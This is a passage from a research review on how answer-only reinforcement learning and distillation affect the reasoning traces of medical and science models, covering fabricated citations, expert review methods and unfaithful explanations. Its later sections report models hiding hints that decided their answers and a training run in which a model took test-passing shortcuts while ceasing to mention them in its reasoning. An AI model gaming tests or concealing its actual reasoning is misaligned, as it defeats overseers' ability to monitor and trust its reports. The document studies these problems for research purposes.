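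No one has reported such an experiment on HuatuoGPT-o1. Researchers could run one using the case of the pregnant woman with a bladder infection. They would first confirm that the model reliably chooses nitrofurantoin, with and without a trace. They would then rewrite the whole trace to describe a fever, flank pain and a kidney infection, and have the model answer immediately. In a separate run, they would add the fever and flank pain to the case itself. If the model still chose nitrofurantoin after the first change but not after the second, its answer would depend on the patient's signs but not on the written reasoning about them. If it rejected the drug both times, the written reasoning would have influenced its choice.

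## Whether answer-only training causes the flaws

HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained first on GPT-4o's worked solutions and then with an answer-only reward, so even a conclusive test of its reasoning would not show which stage caused any flaws. Most of the expert reviews, including the one of ClinMPO, have the same limitation. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need to train copies of one model on the same questions and change only what the reward depends on. A few teams have done this or something close to it.

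### Claims without a supporting source

The most thorough medical comparison comes from *MedAgent-R1*. Its model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. It then summarizes the evidence, where each claim should cite a retrieved document by number, and answers the question. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 38,000 examples with correct answers and mostly well-supported claims. They then used GRPO to train one copy of the fine-tuned model with an answer-only reward and another with a reasoning reward.

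| | Fine-tuned only | Then answer-only reward | Then reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four collections of medical questions | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| "Fabricated" claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Overlap with physicians' lists of key evidence, out of 100 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Medical correctness, out of 5 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Support from the cited evidence, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |

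Answer-only training raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. The same thing happened with a 14-billion-parameter model, where the share of fabricated claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5%. The reasoning reward reduced that share to 4.3%.

The researchers call a claim "fabricated" if it has no citation or if the cited documents don't support it, so a true statement from memory counts if the model gives no source. One of their examples concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. Both versions trained by reinforcement learning correctly chose metformin with empagliflozin. The answer-only version searched once, found a guideline and cited it properly, but then added two claims without a source, so both count as fabricated. The first, that a trial of empagliflozin had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular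 events, is false. The trial found 14% fewer, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The second claim, about the level of kidney function at which a patient can still take the drug, roughly agrees with the official label.

The last two rows of the table suggest that this distinction matters for the overall result. After answer-only training, the model scored higher for medical correctness but lower for citation support. Some of the gain in correctness must come from the extra right answers. Still, the rise from 16.5% to 31.8% shows that a reader could check fewer of the model's claims against a source, but doesn't establish that more of them were untrue.

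GPT-5.5 judged everything in the table except accuracy. Two physicians then rechecked 300 cited claims, half from each of the reinforcement-learned versions, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of them. They found 29.9% of the answer-only version's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% for the other version. The researchers deliberately picked extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged and left out claims without a citation, so these two percentages don't estimate the overall rates. In a separate blinded review of 200 examples, three physicians rated the use of evidence at an average of 2.87 out of 5 for the answer-only version and 4.32 for the other.

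In this study, physicians read the work of two models that differ only in their reward, a comparison the ClinMPO review lacked. However, the physicians' reported results don't include the fine-tuned model, so the evidence that answer-only training made the citations worse comes from LLM judges.

### Withholding credit for unsupported answers

The reasoning reward in *MedAgent-R1* was

reward = answer × gate + 0.2 × relevant searches + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × searches used

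- *answer* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- *support* comes from a small language model that estimates, for each claim, the probability that a cited document implies it. If every claim scores above 0.7, support is the average. If even one doesn't, support is −0.5.
- *gate* is 1 if support is positive and 0 otherwise.
- *relevant searches* is the share of searches that returned something relevant.
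- *searches used* is the number of searches divided by 8, up to a maximum of 1.

The diabetes case shows the effect. Suppose that every search was relevant and that the supported claims average 0.9.

| Response | Answer-only reward | Reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right drugs, one search, two claims without a source | 1 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.01 = −0.06 |
| Right drugs, three searches, every claim supported | 1 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 1.61 |
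| Wrong drugs, three searches, every claim supported | 0 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 0.61 |

The formula scores a well-supported wrong answer above a right answer with a single unsupported claim, but this did not reduce accuracy. The gate accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the formula, 12.8% of claims were fabricated. When they also removed the support term, the figure was 28.5%, close to the result of answer-only training. Because GPT-5.5 measured the outcome and a different model supplied the reward, the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting errors in the training checker.

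The reasoning reward also recovered some dependence on the evidence. The researchers replaced the retrieved documents with documents for unrelated questions and tested all three versions on 800 questions. The answer-only version still got 69.4% right, a drop of about 5 points from its normal accuracy. The fine-tuned version fell by about 8 points to 61.3%, and the version with the reasoning reward by about 17 points to 58.5%. (The normal accuracies appear to come from the full test collections, so the drops are approximate.)

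So the answer-only version needed its documents least. That is a fault in a model that is supposed to reason from sources, but it helps when a search goes wrong, because this version then gives the most correct answers. Like the test that replaced an X-ray, this test doesn't show whether the written claims affected the answer.

### More hallucinations without any search

A similar decline can occur in a model that doesn't search for documents. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MedQA and tested it on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. LLM judges counted the unsupported or invented claims in each response and the relevant claims that were medically correct.

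| | Before training | Answer-only GRPO | GRPO with a reward for structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.8% | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| Hallucinations per response | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Correct claims per response | 4.66 | 4.71 | 7.13 |

Hallucinations doubled under the answer-only reward while the number of correct claims stayed the same, so a general tendency to write more can't explain the increase. The structure reward gave extra points for separating the analysis from the conclusion and for referring back to the analysis in the conclusion, but it didn't check whether claims were true. Even so, the model trained with it wrote about 9 hallucinations per 100 correct claims, the same as before training, compared with 18 under the answer-only reward. These counts depend entirely on the judges, and Gu and colleagues did not have clinicians read the responses.

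### Evidence that a gene causes a disease

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which experts had already recorded both the answer and the evidence for it. Expert panels of the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) judge how strong the evidence is that a gene causes a disease. They place each gene-disease pair in a class, from "definitive" to "no known disease relationship", and note which kinds of experimental evidence each article contributes, such as an animal with the same defect.

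In the main version of the system, a supervisor model reads the abstracts and decides which specialised models should examine which articles. Each specialised model looks for one kind of evidence and reports to the supervisor, which then picks the class. Only the supervisor was trained, by GRPO. A program compared the class and the evidence with the experts' records for 220 test pairs, so no person or LLM judge assessed the written reasoning. The comparison shows whether the system gathered the evidence that experts considered relevant, but not whether the prose was true.

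The answer-only reward was 4 for the right class, minus 2 for each step between the chosen class and the right one. The hybrid reward gave equal weight to this score and to a score for choosing the right models and articles:

choice score = 8*s*³ − 4

Here *s* is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the supervisor omits a choice it should have made or adds a needless one. Cubing *s* makes the standard demanding, so a supervisor with an *s* of 0.5 gets −3, barely better than the −4 for getting everything wrong. Each malformed request subtracted another half point.

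These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters:

| | Before training | Answer-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right class | 0.314 | 0.786 | 0.750 |
| Evidence, F1 score | 0.353 | 0.184 | 0.501 |
| Evidence exactly as the experts recorded it | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.291 |

Answer-only training made the system far better at choosing the class but cut its F1 score for evidence by nearly half. The share of cases in which its evidence exactly matched the experts' still rose, so its evidence in the other cases must have become much worse. An exact match has an F1 score of 1, which means the other cases averaged about 0.08 after training, down from 0.34 before.

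This was also the most extreme of six results. Lee and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each with and without the specialised models. The answer-only reward lowered the F1 score for evidence in all six comparisons, by between 0.007 and 0.169. They write that it consistently made the process worse, but the share of cases with exactly the right evidence rose in four of the six. The hybrid reward improved both measures of evidence every time. Models trained with it also chose the right class at least as often as those trained with the answer-only reward in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the comparison in the table, where they classified 8 fewer of the 220 cases correctly.

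The 12 trained systems chose the right class 70.5% to 79.5% of the time, while their F1 scores for evidence ranged from 0.164 to 0.575. Choosing the right class evidently depended little on how much of the right evidence a system had collected. With only five classes, a model can often choose correctly from the abstracts alone, or by learning which class is most common.

### Better reasoning about trial results

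The strongest contrary case also comes from medical research. A systematic review pools the results of many trials, so someone has to find the relevant numbers in each paper. In *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*, Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to do this. For an outcome such as remission, the model has to report the number of patients in each group and how many of them had that outcome. For a measured outcome, such as a score, it has to report each group's mean, standard deviation and size.

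They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on worked explanations. Llama 3.1, in its largest version, had written these with the right numbers in front of it, so they were post-hoc rationales. The other copy learned by GRPO with the reward

reward = 0.8 × (1 + right numbers) / (1 + all numbers) + 0.2 for correct formatting

A response with three of four numbers right earns 0.64 + 0.2 = 0.84. The reward still depends only on the answer. Before training, the model got every number right in 14.9% of 725 test cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 28.4% and reinforcement learning to 42.2%.

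Pronesti and colleagues then labelled the reasoning behind 132 numbers from each copy by hand.

| Label | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right number, sound reasoning that leads to the source | 42 | 34 |
| Right number, sound reasoning that doesn't | 39 | 24 |
| Wrong number, sensible reasoning | 37 | 41 |
| Right number, incorrect reasoning | 3 | 13 |
| Number copied without reasoning | 6 | 0 |
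| Reasoning refers to something not in the paper | 5 | 20 |

After reinforcement learning, 3 of 132 labels (2.3%) were for right numbers with incorrect reasoning, compared with 13 of 132 (9.8%) after fine-tuning. The published table gives the first figure as 2.72%, which is probably 2.27% with two digits swapped.

The rate among right numbers alone is more useful. For the reinforcement-learned copy, 84 numbers are labelled as right, 3 of them with incorrect reasoning (3.6%). For the fine-tuned copy, 71 are labelled as right, 13 of them with incorrect reasoning (18.3%). The last two labels don't show whether the number was right. Even in the case least favourable to reinforcement learning, where all 11 of its numbers with these labels were right and none of the fine-tuned copy's 20 were, its rate would be 14.7% (14 of 95), below the fine-tuned copy's 18.3%.

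The review has weaknesses that this arithmetic can't correct. The researchers graded their own models, and they don't mention involving a clinician, blinding the graders or measuring how well they agreed. Two of them, master's students in language processing, had earlier marked where the right numbers appeared in the papers. The 132 labels come from only 30 papers. Some outcomes need four numbers and others need six, so 24 papers of the first kind and 6 of the second would give exactly 132 labels. Confused reasoning in one trace could therefore account for several labels, and the 13 could come from as few as three traces.

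One example from Pronesti and colleagues shows both the improvement and a possible grading error. The question was how many patients had a serious adverse event on the drug belimumab and how many on a placebo. The fine-tuned copy reasoned about deaths, counted one and none, and then answered 10 and 5. The copy trained by reinforcement learning found the right table, which gave 16.2% of 111 patients and 19.5% of 113, and answered 17 and 22. The paper calls this a correct inference, but 16.2% of 111 rounds to 18, not 17.

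The comparison also has no baseline, because nobody labelled the untrained model's reasoning. The copy trained by reinforcement learning may have improved, or fine-tuning on Llama's explanations may have made the other copy worse.

### Worse reasoning without reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can do that. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a much larger DeepSeek model's solutions to MedQA questions, without reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. When the model answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%.

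An LLM judge, Kimi-K2.6, then assessed each reasoning step separately and was told to ignore how confident or fluent it sounded. Of the steps the judge gave a verdict on, 30.6% were wrong before distillation and 50.3% after. The average trace went from about 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones to 3.2 of each. The DeepSeek model's own solutions had an error rate of 17.3%, so the student learned to write like its teacher without learning enough medicine to get the details right.

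Even on the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate in its reasoning rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If developers trained the next model only on traces with correct answers, many of these errors would remain in the training data.

A clinical expert also read 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Adjusted for how the steps were sampled, the student's error rate was 27.4% before distillation and 40.7% after it, and the teacher's was 2.4%. If the 150 steps were divided evenly, each rate is based on about 50, and chance could produce a 13-point gap between the two versions of the student. The expert's review therefore agrees with the judge's that errors increased, but adds little evidence about the size of the increase. Two other LLM judges found much lower error rates, but both also reported a rise. Kimi-K2.6 reported a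 rise too, from 28.8% to 46.2%, when it couldn't see the answer key.

Accuracy could rise because choosing an option requires much less than explaining it. On 123 of the 159 questions that the majority vote newly got right, the correct option was already the base model's second most frequent answer, so a modest shift in how often the model chose each option was enough to change the result.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the distilled model was only justifying a decision it had already made. They cut its traces off at successive points and measured the probability of each option. Before any reasoning, the base model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the distilled model. This suggests that the distilled model's answers depended more on its reasoning, even though that reasoning was less accurate.

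Experts have reviewed the reasoning of several models, including DeepMedix-R1 and ether0, that learned from another model's reasoning traces before any reinforcement learning. Some of these models' flaws may come from that earlier stage. But distillation doesn't always introduce flaws. In Chem-R, the share of fabricated claims fell during supervised fine-tuning and stayed level during answer-only reinforcement learning.

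### How tightly the answer constrains the reasoning

Models can therefore have these flaws without answer-only reinforcement learning, and such training doesn't always produce them. Whether it does seems to depend largely on whether flawed reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

When an exam question has four options, a bad argument can easily end in the right one through luck, memory or elimination. But the number of patients with a serious adverse event could be any of dozens or hundreds of values, so a model that reads the wrong table will nearly always report the wrong number. If half of all traces are sound and 90% of those reach the right answer, the formula of Wen and colleagues gives sound traces an average advantage of only about +0.08 when 85% of flawed traces also succeed, and +0.8 when only 10% do.

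This explains why answer-only training might fail to improve reasoning, but not why it would make reasoning worse. For that to happen, the unwanted kind of reasoning has to reach the right answer at least as often as the wanted kind. This may well have been the case in *MedAgent-R1*. The answer-only version got 69.4% of questions right with useless documents, so it could often answer correctly from memory, while retrieved documents can be irrelevant. Fine-tuning had taught the model to cite its sources, but answer-only training didn't reward it for doing so.

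The best evidence on the mechanism comes from Yu and colleagues, who measured on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks how much a trace affected the answer and whether another model could recover the answer from it. On tasks where both measures were low after answer-only training, a copy trained to answer immediately did about 5 points better on average than the copy that reasoned. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the copy that reasoned was 18 points ahead. So when a model could learn a task without reasoning, the reward did little to make its reasoning useful. For example, in a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, the trained model described a general plan and never worked out the intermediate grids, but in geometry problems it wrote out the equations it needed.

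Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On most tasks with smaller gains, the answer was harder to recover from the traces after training. This pattern comes from one set of tasks, so 50 points should not be treated as a general threshold, but the 5-point gain in *MedAgent-R1* is far below it.

A model's starting point also matters. Yu and colleagues found that the tasks with useful traces after training tended to be those with useful traces before it. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations, with the answers left out, before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the other model could recover the answer from about 65% of traces, compared with less than 10% without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either measure to the reward, without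 any worked explanations, improved the traces by a similar amount but left accuracy about the same.

That result seems to contradict the distillation audit, in which worked explanations made the reasoning worse, but the tasks differ. The steps in a number puzzle require little outside knowledge, so a model that learns the method can carry it out, whereas a medical explanation consists largely of facts that the student may not know. The student's ability also matters. When Jiang and colleagues used a weaker student, Mistral-7B, distillation raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 67.6% and lowered its error rate from 56.5% to 49.1%. They suggest that the danger is greatest for a student good enough to imitate an expert's style but not to get each claim right.

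The researchers also tested whether the problem disappears when the answer constrains the explanation more tightly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the error rate barely changed, from 9.2% before distillation to 8.6% after. On grade-school mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, it rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. This rise is harder to reconcile with the idea that a loose link between reasoning and answer causes the errors. The teacher's own solutions contained more errors than the base model's, so the quality of the examples must matter too.

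The verdict also depends on the measure used, since a model could improve on one measure and get worse on another. Answer-only training reduced support from cited sources in one medical study and increased judged hallucinations in another. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that it made the traces of general vision-language models more likely to contradict the final answer. A reward for consistency corrected this, but training became unstable when they combined the reward with deliberately misleading examples.

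The harmful cases therefore tend to combine a short list of possible answers, a model that can often find the right one without the reasoning it writes, and no check on individual claims. The trial-number task has a wider range of possible answers and a score for each number, and either difference could explain its good result. When Pronesti and colleagues rewarded only responses with every number right, the model was about 2 points less accurate at predicting a trial's conclusion, but they didn't review its reasoning. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same medical questions with answer-only rewards, one choosing from four options and the other writing its answer freely. If clinicians found more false claims behind the first copy's right answers, the number of options would be a cause of the worse reasoning and not just a feature of the tasks where it occurred.

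## What an expert review of reasoning can justify

An experiment like that would depend on clinicians recognising false claims, but clinicians often disagree about the reasoning they read. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *ClinicRealm*. They had general language models predict from hospital records whether a patient would die during the stay or be readmitted within 30 days. Five clinicians then rated the reasoning behind the predictions from 1 to 5. The figures in brackets show how well the clinicians agreed.

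| Prediction and source | Accuracy and safety | Logic and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from charted measurements | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) | 4.03 (0.57) |
| Readmission, from charted measurements | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) | 4.05 (0.35) |
| Death, from the discharge summary | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) | 4.65 (0.43) |
| Readmission, from the discharge summary | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) | 3.13 (0.66) |

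The bracketed figures are values of kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians each sort 100 traces into sound and flawed, and agree on 84. If each calls half the traces flawed, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. If each calls only 10 flawed, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. In the second case, both physicians flag only two of the same traces, so they mostly disagree about which traces are flawed despite their 84% raw agreement. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites an audit of 21 LLM judges in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

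Averaged over the four tasks, the clinicians' kappa was 0.63 for accuracy and 0.46 for logic and completeness, so they agreed more about whether the reasoning was accurate than about whether it was logical and complete. Some of the low values may come from ratings that bunch near the top of the scale, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. The number of shared cases also matters. Each clinician rated 20 cases from a pool of 100. Covering the whole pool would have left no case with two readers, so they must have shared some cases and left others unread.

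Clinicians also disagree about human reasoning. In the review by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, an early rubric for medical trainees' notes had a reliability of only 0.53 to 0.64, and a revised version reached 0.84. Better-defined criteria probably help, as they did for the Korean lawyers who checked lists of legal issues.

### What the reviewers know

The five clinicians saw what had happened to each patient. They found a false statement about the patient in 17 of 60 false alarms (predictions of a death or readmission that didn't occur) and in none of the 39 correct predictions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that false alarms mostly come from factual errors.

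That may be right, but knowing the outcome could produce the same pattern. A clinician who knows that the patient went home well will search the reasoning for whatever misled the model, and has less reason to search when the prediction was correct. Having a second group read the same traces with the outcomes hidden would show how much knowing the outcome affects the reviews.

However, reviewers can be too generous when they have nothing to check the reasoning against. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, had experts write worked solutions to 500 hard medical questions and compared ways of scoring 12 models' reasoning. Human experts gave the models average scores between 0.45 and 0.76. An LLM judge with the worked solutions gave similar scores, from 0.48 to 0.77. Without the solutions, the judge scored every model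 between 0.82 and 0.91, and its scores for individual responses correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27, compared with 0.68 to 0.87 with the solutions).

A specialist physician needs a worked solution less than a small LLM judge does, but may still miss an error in an unfamiliar field. One compromise is to have reviewers judge the reasoning trace first, then show them the worked solution and record which judgments they change.

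Hiding the models' names is easier, and it stops reviewers from favouring the model they expect to win. But they can still recognise a model by its style, as they could have with ClinMPO and Chem-R, or notice which answer is right.

### Whole traces and single steps

Experts who rate a whole trace can reward qualities other than correctness. The physicians who judged the chest X-ray traces preferred DeepMedix-R1's, although the share of correct steps was no higher. Judging each step separately shows where the errors are, but it can miss what the model left out. Most of DeepSeek-R1's steps about the man with the threatened leg were correct, but the model omitted heparin.

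Averaging over a checklist can also hide such omissions. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria in a clinician's rubric, but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. A model could score well overall and still regularly leave out the instruction to send the patient to hospital.

Careful reading is also slow. The experts in the study by Zhou and colleagues needed about 62 hours to score reasoning on 500 questions, or more than seven minutes per question. This is one reason so many reviews cover only a few dozen traces.

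### What 50 clean traces rule out

Suppose a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen traces that led to right answers and finds no flaw in any of them. If a share *p* of all such traces is flawed, the chance of drawing 50 sound ones is

(1 − *p*)^50

If an expert finds no flaws in a random sample of 50 traces that reached right answers, the true rate of flawed traces could still be several percent. If the rate is 2%, a sample of this size will be clean 36% of the time, so the result is no surprise. If the rate is 6%, the sample will be clean about 4.5% of the time. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate where this chance falls to 5%, which here is 5.8%. The review therefore rules out a rate much above 6%, but not a rate of 5%, which would mean 50 flawed traces in every thousand right answers. To lower the limit to 1%, the expert would have to read about 300 traces without finding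 a flaw.

The 5.8% figure assumes that the reviewer notices every flaw. A reviewer who notices only 70% of flaws is as likely to find none in 50 traces when the true rate is 8.3% (5.8% / 0.7) as a perfect reviewer is when it is 5.8%. Reading more steps from the same few traces doesn't help much, because errors tend to cluster within traces.

For the 39 correct predictions in *ClinicRealm*, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 7% for false statements, even if the clinicians missed none. Zhu and colleagues also describe missed deaths and readmissions as failures of clinical logic, in which the model identified the risk factors but underestimated their combined weight. They had only one such case, and one flawed trace out of one is compatible with any true rate above 5%.

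### Explanations that leave out the hint

Even a large panel of careful reviewers can only judge what the model wrote. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested what influenced three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) and also collected ratings from physicians and laypeople.

In the most informative test, the researchers added a sentence claiming that a particular option was correct to each of 100 MedQA questions. This hint was sometimes false. The models then answered and explained their reasoning in two to four sentences.

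| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a true hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy with a false hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that followed the false hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the false hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

A false hint usually changed the answer, but two of the models never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, and followed it equally often whether or not it mentioned it. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler references.

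The true hints matter more for expert review. With them, the models gave 299 right answers in 300 runs, compared with 267 without, and none of the 300 explanations mentioned the hint. So about 32 right answers seem to have come from the hint. A physician who read only the question and the explanation might find every statement true and the conclusion well supported, but could not tell that the model had been given the answer.

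The study's other causal test is weaker. The researchers blanked out the words that a reasoning step had cited from the question, and the answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time. In their printed example, a baby with silver hair has a rare immune disorder. They removed the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" but kept the next sentence, in which bacterial infections had put him in hospital several times.

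*Faithful or Just Plausible?* also reports that removing evidence improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this compares rates from two groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 originally had 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. When its answer was wrong, 31% of removals corrected it, and when its answer was right, 5% of removals spoiled it. Per 100 questions, removals therefore corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6, which fits the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%.

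The three models replied to 30 posts from an online medical forum. Five physicians, who didn't know which model had written which reply, scored all three between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5 for logical consistency. The models' scores varied more for accuracy (3.5 to 4.0) and completeness (3.0 to 4.2). Ten laypeople trusted ChatGPT-5 and Claude almost equally, although the physicians found Claude's replies less accurate and much less complete. The physicians' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.49, which implies only about 0.16 for a single physician.

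So the same models can write replies that physicians find logical and explanations that omit what decided the answer. But the physicians rated forum replies, while the hints were added to exam questions, so the study doesn't measure both in the same texts. Researchers could do that by asking physicians to rate explanations written with and without a hint. If the ratings were the same, the physicians' approval wouldn't indicate whether a hint had influenced the answer.

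### Whether a trace helps its reader

A reviewer has the time and the instructions to look for faults, but a busy doctor may only skim the reasoning trace. To learn how traces affect decisions, researchers have to randomly assign clinicians to see either the model's answer alone or the answer with its trace, and include cases that the model got wrong.

They also have to report right and wrong answers separately. For example, a model might be right in 90 cases out of 100, and seeing the trace might make clinicians accept 95% of its right answers instead of 80%, but also 60% of its wrong ones instead of 40%. The trace would look helpful overall because clinicians would accept about 13 more right answers, but they would also accept 6 wrong answers instead of 4. Speed and confidence can rise whether or not clinicians accept more wrong answers, so we can't tell which happened with the radiologists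 who worked faster and more confidently with full traces.

A trace that contains a false statement about the patient gives a clinician who checks the record a reason to distrust the answer. In *ClinicRealm*, traces could have given such a warning for at most 28% of the false alarms, because the reviewers found no such statement in the other 72%.

### What the reader uses the trace for

A review can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

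| Use | What has to be true | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taking only the answer | The model is usually right on cases like this one | Accuracy on similar cases |
| Acting on the stated reasons, teaching from them or training another model on them | The claims are true and support the answer | Checks of individual claims, including those behind right answers |
| Watching the trace for signs that the model is going wrong | The trace reflects what decides the answer | Perturbation tests |

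Researchers often assume the third without testing it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. GPT-4o classified 14 of the 35 medical papers, and 3 of the 13 in law and finance, as relying on the written reasoning as an account of how the model works. These shares are rough, especially for law and finance.

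Barez and colleagues distinguish faults in traces by what a reader can still conclude, and they don't advise people to ignore traces. If a model makes an error in its reasoning and silently corrects it, the answer may be right even though the written reasoning is wrong. If the model also used a memorised shortcut that it didn't write down, the trace is incomplete but not necessarily false, and may be useful once someone has checked it. If a hint decided the answer and the trace gives other reasons, the trace is misleading.

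In some cases, there are strong reasons to judge a model only by its accuracy. Doctors prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, although they don't fully know how. If a model has been right in 950 of the last 1,000 cases at a clinic, its answer for the next similar patient has about a 95% chance of being right, whatever reasoning it writes first. A urine culture result invented in that reasoning can't harm the patient if nobody reads it and the drug is correct. In chemistry, a program or an experiment can often test the proposed molecule directly. Someone who wants only the answer could hide the reasoning.

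Critics reply that the next case may not be similar. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo cite a study by Alaa and colleagues in which correct answers to exam questions only weakly predicted correct answers on real cases, and the model that ranked higher on exams could rank lower on real cases. For example, a model that never checks kidney function may do well on exams but fail with a patient whose kidneys don't work.

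However, an expert review cannot fully support this reply. A true and relevant paragraph about kidney function predicts how the model will treat the next patient only if it reflects what the model relied on. If the model wrote the paragraph to justify a drug it had already chosen, it may write an equally good one for the wrong drug.

Defenders of accuracy can also accept the objection and test more widely. MamaBench, described by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, contains 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis. A model that gets both right has responded to that detail, whether or not it mentioned it. Such tests cover only the changes that someone thought to make. For other changes, it helps to know what the model's answers depend on, and perturbation tests show this better than its written reasoning does.

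### Penalising what a model writes

An accident at Google shows how training can make a trace less suited to the third use. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

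Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion would have looked like a great improvement to someone monitoring the traces.

The model didn't take fewer shortcuts either. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave them out more often. The affected run was small and was not used in any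 released model. Other companies have made similar mistakes, as the title of Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* indicates ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning the trace).

Training on reviewers' approval carries the same risk. A medical model might write "I'm not sure, but nitrofurantoin is usually the answer to questions like this", which a physician would reasonably mark down. The model can earn a better mark by learning more about antibiotics or by leaving the sentence out, and leaving it out is much easier. If the guess is usually right, the reward for the answer will keep the model guessing. ClinMPO's penalty for wavering creates some pressure to leave out such admissions of uncertainty.

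Rewarding claims that a program or an expert has checked against facts can remove falsehoods from the trace, as when a penalty stops the model from mentioning the invented urine culture. A reviewer's disapproval can instead remove the admission of a guess, which is a true statement about how the model reached its answer.

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) offer a more general rule in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. If a trace cannot both score well and accurately describe the work that earns the reward for the answer, the rewards for the trace and the answer conflict, and the model learns to hide what it is doing. If a trace can do both, it should stay readable. They trained models on two tasks, inserting hidden flaws into code and tracking a series of coin flips, and the rule correctly predicted which rewards would make the traces less informative.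 Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn.

By this rule, a reward for true claims is usually safe, because a model can choose the right drug from true facts about the patient and write those facts down. It stops being safe when the model relies on something the checker won't accept. For example, if only claims from the patient's chart earn credit, a model that recognises the exam question gets more reward for citing the chart than for saying it recognised the question. Rewarding true claims also doesn't make the model use them to reach its answer, as Chem-R's retraining suggested.

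Kaufmann and colleagues also assume that the model does its important reasoning in the written trace. The tests on Chem-R and HuatuoGPT-o1 give some reason to doubt this for chemistry and medicine.

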